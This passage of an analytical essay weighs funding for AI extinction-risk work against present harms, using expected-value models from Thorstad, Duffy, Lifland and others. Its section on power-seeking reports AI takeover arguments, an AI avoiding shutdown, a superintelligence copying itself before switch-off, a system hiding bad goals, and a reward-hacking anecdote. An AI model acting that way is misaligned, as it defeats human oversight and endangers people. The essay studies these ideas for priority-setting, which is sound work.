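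value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = **v(1 − r) ÷ r**

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The gain is **f × v**, and r has dropped out. Halving this century's risk works out as follows:

| | r = 20% | r = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future before | 4v | 49v |
| This century's risk after halving | 10% | 1% |
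| Value of the future after | 4.5v | 49.5v |
| Gain | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Both cuts are worth 0.5v, even though the first removes ten percentage points of risk and the second removes only one. A world with a 20% risk in every century lasts about five centuries on average, counting this one, while a world with a 2% risk lasts about fifty. The first cut therefore gives a 10% chance of gaining 5v, and the second a 1% chance of gaining 50v. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth only v in either world.

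Reducing risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when risk is high. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%. So someone who believes extinction risk is high, and will stay high permanently, has less reason to expect enormous benefits from reducing it now.

Thorstad then tries to recover the large numbers while keeping the risk at 20% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in the basic model. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the cut is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v, and with the cube about 60v. With no growth, lowering the risk by 10% in every century, rather than just this one, is worth about 0.56v. The gains become very large only when the risk is low. At a risk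 of 0.2% per century, for example, the same 10% cut in this century's risk is worth almost 50,000v under squared growth.

These results depend on gradual growth. In the discussion of Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a commenter pointed out that a civilisation using even one percent of the sun's energy might produce a billion times as much value per century as ours does. If humanity reached that level within a century or two, reducing this century's risk would be enormously valuable even with a constant 20% risk. Thorstad argues that such scenarios require rapid expansion to start soon, and he sees little reason to expect that.

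He also thinks Bostrom's "millionth of a percentage point" makes a difficult task sound easy. If the risk is constant, it must be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive now also have little control over the risk in most of those centuries.

Future population could also be much smaller than the cautious estimates. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. On that assumption, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing drives humanity extinct. But the projection extends present trends over many centuries, and an expected value has to include the chance that it is wrong. A 1% chance of 100 trillion future lives adds a trillion lives to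 the expected value, far more than the 20 to 30 billion projected.

### How much is left if the risk stays high

Thorstad's result rules out astronomical value, but a century of human life is still worth a great deal. The following table shows how much good Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion does on different views of the future if v is 10 billion lives. The rows with constant risk use the total risk from all causes, of which AI contributes only 0.1 percentage points this century.

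| What counts | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive only | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Future with a constant 20% risk per century | 500,000 | $2,000 |
| Future with a constant 2% risk per century | 5 million | $200 |
| 100 trillion future lives | 1 billion | $1 |
| 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁹ | one ten-billionth of a dollar |

Even at a constant 20% risk, the project looks about twice as cost-effective as malaria nets and 250 times as cost-effective as the invented anti-fraud unit, which costs $500,000 per life-equivalent. That ranking depends on Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. If the money prevents only 0.1% of the catastrophes, the cost rises to $20,000 per life, and malaria nets are far more cost-effective.

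Thorstad also accepts that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and he says his argument does little to challenge such work.

### The time of perils

Many people who think extinction risk is high expect it to fall eventually. They think humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. In their view, new technology makes the next few centuries dangerous, but if humanity survives them, the risk falls to almost nothing.

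Thorstad models this with N dangerous centuries at risk r, followed by permanent safety at a much lower risk. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + **f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × value of the safe future**

The first term is never more than v. The second can be far larger, because a future with a risk of 0.01% per century is worth about 10,000v. With 10 billion lives per century, that is 100 trillion lives, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate.

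Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v, compared with 0.1v if the risk never falls. If the risk falls only to 0.1%, the cut is worth 16v. If it takes twenty centuries to fall to 0.01%, the cut is worth 3v, since humanity would probably die out in one of the other nineteen. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with one who faces it for a year. The first should do a lot to survive today, but the second is almost certain to die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

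This model also partly restores the usual link between danger and urgency, because the second term grows with r until r reaches 1/N. With two dangerous centuries, the work is more valuable at a risk of 20% than at 2%.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety later and finds all of them too weak:

- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become more prudent and united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to each of those governments. He thinks the fall in risk would have to be far larger than that could explain.
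- **Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model has richer societies spending more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but Aschenbrenner assumes that consumption causes the risk, whereas most of the worry is about new technology. He also assumes that societies spend the right amount, and countries have an incentive to leave the cost to others.
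- **Space.** Settling other planets protects against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Hostile AI or an engineered disease might well reach Mars too.

He leaves AI out, except in a footnote in *High risk, low reward*, where he mentions that advanced AI might end the dangerous period and says the question is too large for the paper. In a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2023), a short account of the paper, Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. The omission is serious if the question is whether to fund work on AI.

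*Extinction risk and longtermism* presents the argument that humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, whereas an asteroid could hit in any century. If humanity survives, a benevolent AI might also protect it against other threats. Wei Dai, in the same discussion as Larks, asked what could keep the risk at 10% per century for ever once a civilisation had discovered all the important technologies and built defences against them. He put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

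Others doubt that surviving the first advanced AI would eliminate later risks. The commenter titotal called it wishful thinking to expect AI to lower every risk to almost zero forever, and calculated that permanently halving a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer working in AI, argued that the danger would recur as long as humans are less capable than the systems they try to contain.

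Nobody can settle this, but even a small chance that the large numbers are right greatly raises the expected value. If someone gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and 99% to a constant risk of 20%, then cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 1.7v to them, or 17 times its value under constant risk alone. To bring the value back near 0.1v, Thorstad would need to show that a short time of perils is extremely unlikely, and raising doubts about the arguments for it is not enough.

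The 1% must be the chance that the same world is in high danger now and safe later. A commenter on Thorstad's post warned that analysts can easily take the high risk from worlds that stay dangerous and the long future from worlds that were never in much danger. Multiplying the two averages then overstates the benefit.

### Preventing extinction or postponing it

Vasco Grilo makes a different objection in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024). He accepts that the future has an astronomical expected value, which he puts at 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, but denies that reducing near-term extinction risk adds much to it. Lowering that risk moves probability away from worlds where humanity dies out soon, and Grilo expects nearly all of it to go to worlds that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

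Grilo illustrates this with 101 possible futures. Future 0 is extinction and is worth nothing. Future 1 is worth 9, future 2 is worth 99, and so on up to almost 10¹⁰⁰. If a project eliminates future 0 but all of that future's probability goes to future 1, the gain can't be more than 9. Grilo thinks probability is harder to move to a much better future than to a slightly better one, just as mass takes more effort to move farther. He adds that when researchers can measure a project's effects accurately, as in global health, those effects fade within decades or at most a few centuries.

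Owen Cotton-Barratt replied by imagining a risk that has a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise has no effect. Removing that risk must raise the expected value of the future by about 1%. Grilo agreed but said that removing such a sudden and total risk would be practically impossible. Cotton-Barratt also gave the example of childbirth, which takes up perhaps a millionth of a person's life, though medical care during it can add decades.

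The commenter tobycrisford expressed the gain from lowering this year's extinction risk as the size of the reduction multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives the year. Grilo can avoid a large product only if surviving this year makes later extinction more likely, by just enough to leave the chance of a long future unchanged. Grilo confirmed that he expects something like this, because he thinks delaying extinction is much easier than securing a great future. But tobycrisford saw no reason why getting better at preventing extinction in 2025 should make it more likely in 2026. He agreed with Grilo's conclusion for Thorstad's reason instead, that the future may not have astronomical expected value.

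That reply seems right in general, but Grilo's point does apply to some projects. A safety technique that controls one generation of AI systems but fails on the next may protect people for only a few years. A funder who relies on the large numbers therefore needs to ask whether a project helps humanity get through the whole dangerous period. Another commenter, finm, compared humanity's position to that of a healthy young person stranded on an island, who must survive one dangerous week on a raft to have a normal lifespan. Finm added that some ways of preventing extinction might also rule out the best futures, and that AI could make the future go badly in ways much more likely than extinction.

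### Setting the large numbers against present harms

If the cautious estimate of 100 trillion lives is right and $1 billion has the effect Greaves and MacAskill suppose, the catastrophe project saves one life per dollar. To match that, the anti-fraud unit would have to prevent $5 million of losses for each dollar it spends, instead of $10. No plausible benefit-cost ratio for work on fraud or biased decisions is close to that. Even if the $1 billion were a thousand times less effective, the unit would still have to prevent $5,000 of losses per dollar.

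Someone who accepts these numbers could still fund work on present harms if that work also improved the long-run future. Greaves and MacAskill consider this possibility for bed nets and think it unlikely, because it would be a surprising coincidence if the best project for people now were also the best for people millions of years from now.

Catastrophe work can still come first without very large estimates of the future's value. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 20% per century, and AI contributes 0.1 percentage points of it in this one, the catastrophe project beats the anti-fraud unit if $1 billion removes more than about 0.004% of the AI risk. It beats malaria work at $4,500 per life if the money removes more than about 0.44%. For someone who gives no weight to future people, these thresholds rise to 0.025% and 2.8%.

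## The case for present harms first

Someone can accept expected-value reasoning and agree that extinction would be far worse than any amount of fraud, but still think the next dollar does more good against present harms. They would say that the estimates favouring catastrophe work rely on overly generous guesses, and that work on present harms has advantages the simple formula leaves out.

### Doubts that multiply

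A grant for research on loss of control saves lives only if the danger is real, extra work can reduce it, and the funded project is work of that kind. The project must also avoid making things worse, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner.

As with the lead-paint scanner, we multiply the probabilities of these conditions, each given the ones before it. The last condition works differently, because a harmful project is worse than no project. Suppose that a project, if it has any effect, lowers the risk with probability q and otherwise raises it by the same amount. Its expected value is 2q − 1 times what it would be if any effect were certain to lower the risk. That is half the value when q is 75% and zero when q is 50%.

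The table applies three invented levels of doubt to two earlier estimates, the optimistic commenter's $125 per life and the first toy project's $12,500. It treats each estimate as the cost per life if every condition holds.

| | Mild doubt | Moderate doubt | Heavy doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Extra work can reduce it | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| This project is work of that kind | 80% | 50% | 20% |
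| The project helps, if it has any effect | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Share of the value that remains | 41% | 6.3% | 0.16% |
| $125 per life becomes | $305 | $2,000 | $78,000 |
| $12,500 per life becomes | $30,500 | $200,000 | $7.8 million |

Somebody in the moderate column takes the danger seriously, but their doubts still reduce the toy project's estimated value to a sixteenth. The project goes from 40 times to 2.5 times as cost-effective as the invented anti-fraud unit, which costs $500,000 per life-equivalent. Under heavy doubt, the unit is much more cost-effective. But somebody who starts from $125 per life should prefer the catastrophe project in every column, so multiplying doubts reverses the ranking only if the starting estimate is fairly cautious.

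Readers can also easily count the same doubt twice. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has probably already allowed for the possibility that the danger isn't real, and should leave out the first row. At the moderate level, the other three doubts together reduce the value to an eighth, which raises the break-even probability eightfold, from 0.025% to 0.2% against the anti-fraud unit and from 2.8% to 22% against health work at $4,500 per life.

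### The argument from power-seeking

Many people who think the danger is real rely on the argument that advanced AI systems will seek power and take it from humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by Joe Carlsmith, who claims that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
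3. Systems that pursue the right goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad gives no probabilities, but invented ones show how much the overall chance depends on the chance of each step. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all six is 26%. At 60% each it is 4.7%, and at 50% it is 1.6%.

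Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth steps, whose defenders usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He agrees that power is useful but denies that the rest follows. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe works only if AI systems care so little about anything else that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

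One reason to expect such systems is that training often goes wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad expects some errors of this kind, but thinks modern language models understand instructions too well to make such extreme ones. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would use the method in Russell's example. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

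A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about more capable systems. It doesn't show what an agent will do when it has a task to finish, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that, for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. A system that has been shut down has no options left, so most of those assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that we can't tell which assignment training will produce by counting the possible ones. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decent person any more likely to harm her.

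He adds a thought experiment in which designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. The theorem implies that if the network is big enough, entering it is the better choice under most reward assignments. If real agents would enter it, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if they would treat the network much the same as being switched off, the number of options is a poor guide to what they will do.

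Thorstad concludes that doubts about speculative threats may make other causes relatively more attractive, including immediate harms from AI, poverty and global health. How much more attractive depends on how much of a person's risk estimate comes from power-seeking. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10%, with 7 percentage points from power-seeking and 3 from everything else. If Thorstad persuades them to cut the 7 points by three-quarters, their estimate falls to 4.75%. Catastrophe work then loses about half its value, which is far too little to close a fortyfold gap with the anti-fraud unit. Thorstad also shows only that leading arguments fail to establish the power-seeking claim, and a claim that hasn't been established can still have a 5% chance of being true.

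Other critics think humans will have many chances to intervene, such as by refusing to build a dangerous system or by switching it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find this argument unconvincing for a superintelligent system that already exists, since it could copy itself elsewhere before anyone switched it off. They consider earlier intervention more promising, but it requires people to recognise the danger in time and to cooperate. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading lab paused.

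### More than one route

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single argument understates the total risk if catastrophe can happen in other ways. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction. In one, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human survival. In the other, which doesn't require any AI system to seek power, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, most worryingly by creating new biological weapons.

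Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each requiring six steps with a 60% chance apiece. Each route has a 4.7% chance, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 13.4%. If all three share the same first two steps, the total falls only slightly, to 12.3%. Simply multiplying the chances of each step also gives the wrong answer when the steps are linked. If two claims each have a 50% chance and are always true or false together, the chance that both are true is 50%, not 25%. Carlsmith avoids this mistake by making each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps.

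This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a long chain that the total risk must be tiny, but it is a weaker argument for funding a particular project. A method that stops AI systems from seeking power reduces the risk from only one route, so its value still depends on that route's 4.7%. The other routes slightly reduce that value, because humanity might survive the first danger and die of another. The higher total raises the value only of work that helps on several routes at once.

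Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to act against the threat of extinction even without agreement on its probability, because the harm could be irreversible. This legal argument doesn't require an expected-value calculation. It may be a reason for some regulation, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend or what to fund first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty, since they think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

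### Learning what works

A foundation that funds anti-fraud programmes can find out within a few years which ones failed and stop paying for them. Suppose it funds ten, each with a 50% chance of preventing $20 of losses per dollar spent and a 50% chance of preventing none. The average is $10, the same as for the invented anti-fraud unit. If the foundation never checks, it will keep preventing about $10 per dollar. If it checks after a year and moves all the money to the programmes that worked, it will prevent $20 per dollar from then on, averaging $18 over five years.

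The cost per life-equivalent then falls from $500,000 to about $278,000. If the victims earn $25,000 a year instead of $50,000, it falls further, to $139,000. That is less than the toy catastrophe project's $200,000 per life under moderate doubt, so work on a present harm is more cost-effective without any extreme assumption about AI risk.

Both figures count only people now alive. If catastrophe work also protects 100 trillion future lives, the toy project costs $16 per life even under moderate doubt, and no likely improvement in anti-fraud work could match that. The gain from feedback is also smaller in practice, because evaluations cost money and are sometimes wrong, and returns diminish as successful programmes grow.

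People who work on catastrophic risk get some feedback too. For example, they can plant a flaw in a model and see whether a new method finds it, but they then have to assume that the method would also work on much more capable systems. Nobody can observe whether the method lowered the chance of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if superintelligent AI threatens humanity, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. The shortage of feedback reduces what each dollar can be expected to achieve, but it isn't a reason to wait, since the decisive evidence would arrive too late to use.

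Work on present harms also faces a series of doubts. The harm may be smaller than reported, the programme may not reach the victims, and the criminals may move on to other people. Closing down one kind of scam may push them towards something worse. If an analyst applies the moderate column to both sides, both costs rise sixteenfold and the ranking doesn't change. Present-harm work has the advantage that analysts can replace many of these guesses with measurements, but an anti-fraud unit doesn't have that advantage until someone evaluates it.

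### Benefits that arrive either way

If the arguments about catastrophe turn out to be wrong, money spent on preventing it will have achieved little, while the people the anti-fraud unit protected will still have their savings. This makes present-harm work attractive to a cautious funder, but it doesn't raise the work's expected value, because the first row of the table already includes the chance that the danger isn't real.

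Critics sometimes add that AI threatens humanity only because people are careless, selfish or malicious. We already have good reasons to guard against those failings, they argue, and doing so would also lower the risk of extinction, so AI takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty.

Swoboda and colleagues think the last step fails. The critic has to explain why people shouldn't do both, and finding out which failings could lead to extinction may require studying takeover scenarios. The argument also becomes trivial if the critic counts every mistake as human frailty, because every harm from any technology would then have the same cause. A funder would need to know how much the next dollar spent on ordinary precautions lowers the risk of extinction, compared with one spent on the risk directly.

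Another common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from present harms. If that is true, catastrophe work is worth less than it appears. If every dollar spent on it caused someone else to withdraw a dollar from anti-fraud work, the toy project would lose only 2.5% of its value at a cost of $12,500 per life, but 40% at $200,000.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that concern about catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. They note that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Druzin and colleagues report that the Trump administration has since revoked that order. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which funds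 work on existential risk, so readers may want evidence on attention from a more independent source.

### Present harms as a path to catastrophe

Work on present harms might also lower the risk of catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk. On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions and economies until a further shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

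Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too weak and divided to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

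The formula can include this possibility through a spillover share, σ. It is the amount by which a dollar of present-harm work lowers extinction risk, as a fraction of what a dollar of catastrophe work achieves. With c and the other terms as before,

good done per dollar of present-harm work = 1 ÷ c + σ × (elasticity × p × N ÷ S)

and the break-even probability becomes

**p\* = S ÷ [elasticity × N × c × (1 − σ)]**

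A spillover share of 10% raises the break-even probability by about a ninth, a share of 50% doubles it, and a share of 90% multiplies it by ten. At 100% or more, catastrophe work never has the higher expected value, because present-harm work reduces the risk at least as much and also helps people now.

Even a small share can greatly increase the value of present-harm work. With the toy inputs and a share (σ) of 10%, the anti-fraud unit's cost per life-equivalent drops from $500,000 to $100,000, and four-fifths of the good it does comes from lowering extinction risk. The catastrophe project is still eight times as cost-effective. Anyone who defends the unit mainly because it lowers extinction risk has accepted that this risk matters most, and should look for whatever lowers it most per dollar.

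Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate the spillover share, σ. Suppose the accumulative and decisive paths carry equal risk, and a 1% rise in spending on either lowers its risk by the same percentage. If the world already spends ten times as much on harms along the accumulative path as on the decisive path, an extra dollar there reduces risk by a tenth as much, so σ is 10%. At those spending levels, σ would reach 100% only if the accumulative path carried ten times the risk of the decisive path.

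Few sources offer evidence on which is closer to the truth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, uses the same distinction and lists mass unemployment among the accumulative risks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to everyday use of AI, but describes its scenario as illustrative, not as evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose average estimate was a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 from people acting on false beliefs, if companies and governments added no new safeguards. That suggests many experts take slow-building harms seriously, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction.

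Societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The 2040 scenario also needs many things to go wrong together, and the doubts about each compound, as they do for an AI takeover.

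Kasirzadeh also accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. Protecting power grids and payment systems from AI-assisted attacks plausibly makes a collapse less likely. An audit of one company's hiring software might do applicants a lot of good, but it is harder to see how it would reduce the chance of collapse. Kasirzadeh points out that interpretability research, which tries to explain how AI systems reach their outputs, began with social harms and now also helps people study existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think that regulating current harms may also reduce the chance of extinction.

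### The missing estimate for bias

In 2018, an investor who reviews AI safety charities for donors wrote dismissively about work on algorithmic bias. He was also unworried about mass unemployment because he thought solving alignment well enough to prevent extinction would probably solve it too. In the forum discussion, one reader objected to his treatment of bias. Another reader, more sympathetic to the focus on long-term safety, asked whether anybody had seen a study, or even a solid rough estimate, showing that AI bias was large and tractable enough to deserve further investigation. The second reader thought somebody should work on bias, but that it already got plenty of attention from technology and media companies. The first reader offered no estimate and said they had only meant that bias was a real problem.

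A forum post in January 2020, *What are the most pressing issues in short-term AI policy?*, asked for a ranking of present AI problems by how much good people could do by working on them. Its author suggested starting with narrow questions, such as fairness in American health care, and thought that AI policy in poorer countries was especially neglected. The post drew no comments, and nobody appears to have published such a ranking since.

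Part of the reason may be what researchers measure. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of bias reflect decision-makers' interests because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. A lender could satisfy such a definition without making any rejected applicant better off. Kasy wants researchers to measure how automated decisions change people's welfare. Comparing this work with work on catastrophic risk requires the same measurement.

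To match the toy catastrophe project at $12,500 per life, a programme against biased decisions would have to produce $400 of benefit per dollar spent if the people it helps earn $50,000, or $200 if they earn $25,000. Under moderate doubt about the catastrophe project, the required benefit per dollar falls to $25 and $12.50, respectively.

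## The case that the two are close enough to share the money

Some people who do this calculation conclude that neither kind of work clearly has the higher expected value. They leave out the far future, or count only a few generations of it, and find that the two estimates differ by less than their likely errors. Without such a limit, 100 trillion potential lives would outweigh everything else.

### Cost per life, counting current lives only

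In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland tested a claim that was then popular among people worried about AI. They said preventing extinction would be a top priority even for somebody who cared nothing about future generations. Lifland thought it suspicious that people with such different values should end up with the same priority. He made these rough estimates, counting only people now alive:

| Use of the money | Cost per life-equivalent |
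|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| Reducing existential risk from AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Reducing existential risk from biology | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Health programmes such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

The AI figure starts from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI by 1%. Lifland guessed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He read the 1% as a relative reduction and used Ord's figure of 10% for the risk itself, so the money lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 8 million people in expectation, at $375 per life saved.

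Someone who instead puts the risk at 1% gets a cost of $3,750, almost the same as for malaria nets. If the extra spending also had to continue for a century, the cost would be $12,500.

Two other rows are weaker than they look. The estimate for biology comes from a paper whose figures imply about $104,000 per life. Lifland divided that by roughly 100, partly because the paper called its estimate conservative. The first row is converted from a proposed fund's target of cutting existential risk by one basis point for $100 million to $1 billion. A commenter pointed out that a target doesn't show that any project can meet it.

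In the table, AI work is 12 times as cost-effective as malaria nets, yet Lifland called the two approximately equal, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100. A 12-fold gap would be enormous in global health. But suppose the size of the risk, the share of it that the money removes, and the cost could each be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction. If these errors are independent, they typically combine to a factor of about 16, which is larger than the 12-fold gap.

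Uncertainty doesn't make two expected values equal, though. A donor who expects to save a life for $375 should still prefer AI work, however wide the margin of error, unless there is reason to think the figure is too low. Lifland leaned towards a more pessimistic figure. He suspected that people who work on AI risk overestimate what their work achieves, partly because doing so helps them stay motivated. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours added that dollars spent after the first billion would probably achieve much less.

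The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that advocates could explain the danger of extinction without mentioning future generations. He doubted that Lifland's table answered any question people face. Ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages, he argued, wouldn't consult a cost per life. The effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, already spent more on global health than on AI and animals combined, so it wasn't following such rankings either. A perfectly consistent philosopher would first have to settle other awkward questions, such as whether to count the end of farm animals' suffering as a benefit of human extinction. Alexander said his own view was based on an intuition that extinction is worse than the billions of deaths it involves.

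Lifland replied that people who rely on this intuition should say so when they recruit others, instead of implying that the deaths alone are enough. Alexander's objection is a good reason not to rank causes by the table. It is a weaker objection to Lifland's narrower claim that AI work isn't clearly the best option when only current lives count.

### Counting the next few generations

Laura Duffy's 2023 model for Rethink Priorities covers a range of possible projects instead of one best guess. Duffy counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults die. She assumes population and quality of life stay near current levels or rise slightly, so her results don't depend on a time of perils followed by a vast future.

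Each of her twelve scenarios describes a $100 million project by four inputs: the chance that it affects the risk at all, the chance that any effect is good, the size of the cut if it succeeds, and the relative size of the damage if it backfires. Her third scenario has a 90% chance of some effect and a 55% chance that the effect is good. Suppose success cuts the risk by 2 basis points per $1 billion and a backfire does 30% as much damage. The expected cut is then

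0.9 × (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 0.6) = **0.75 basis points per $1 billion**

Duffy draws the sizes from ranges instead of fixing them, and gets 0.8. Some of her results, with the alternatives for comparison, are:

| Use of the money | Chance of any effect | Chance the effect is good | Expected cut per $1 billion (basis points) | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.15 | 13 |
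| Malaria nets | – | – | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | – | – | – | 73 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher weight on hens | – | – | – | 1,132 |
| Scenario 10 | 90% | 90% | 72 | 8,525 |

Duffy treats two options as comparable if neither is ten times as good as the other. By that standard, projects that cut risk by 0.15 to 0.8 basis points per $1 billion are comparable with malaria nets, and a project that cuts it by about 1.5 basis points is ten times as good as the nets. Duffy considers Scenario 10 implausible. Lifland's figure of $375 per life is equivalent to 3.3 basis points per $1 billion, which puts it among the scenarios she calls possible but not conservative.

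A factor of ten is a loose standard, because it treats Scenario 3 as comparable with nets even though Scenario 3 averts 4.6 times as many DALYs per dollar. A funder who believed the scenario's inputs and cared only about expected value would have no reason to give half the money to nets.

Again, how hard it would be to cut the risk by 1.5 basis points depends on the size of the risk, since that cut is 0.15% of a 10% risk but 15% of a 0.1% risk.

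Counting several generations considerably strengthens the case for work on catastrophic risk. Duffy's results imply that extinction would destroy about 1.2 trillion years of life. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, and they have 32.5 years left on average, the loss is 260 billion years. To be ten times as good as bed nets, a project would then have to cut extinction risk by about 7 basis points per $1 billion, rather than about 1.5.

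On the other hand, nets now look less cost-effective than they did in the model. If a life is worth 33 to 50 healthy years, GiveWell's recent estimate of $5,500 per life saved means nets avert 6 to 9 DALYs per $1,000. Using those figures would make every catastrophe project look two to three times better relative to nets.

Duffy acknowledges that many inputs are guesses and that several favour catastrophe work. Every scenario has a positive expected value, and a backfire usually does less damage than a success does good. The model also assumes that returns don't diminish as spending grows. It shows how much a project must reduce risk to compete with malaria nets, but nobody has shown which scenario, if any, matches a real AI safety project.

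### Disliking the chance of achieving nothing

Duffy's companion report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, begins with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but some people would still choose the first. They may do so out of **difference-making risk aversion**, a dislike of the chance that their own money will do nothing or cause harm.

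To model this, Duffy ranks the possible outcomes by how much difference the money makes and gives extra weight to the worst ones. She describes the strength of the aversion by the chance of saving 1,000 people that a donor would need before preferring that gamble to saving 10 for certain. A donor who cares only about expected value needs a 1% chance, while one with the low level of aversion in her results needs 3%.

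A simple rule reproduces that preference. It raises the chance of doing at least a given amount of good to the power 1.31, which turns 3% into about 1%. In Scenario 3, spending $100 million has roughly a 10-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2.5-in-a-million chance of causing one. The rule shrinks the first chance to about 0.3 in a million. It also lowers the chance of avoiding harm, which raises the weight on causing a catastrophe to 3.3 in a million. The project's value falls from 7.5 millionths of the value of preventing a catastrophe to minus 3 millionths.

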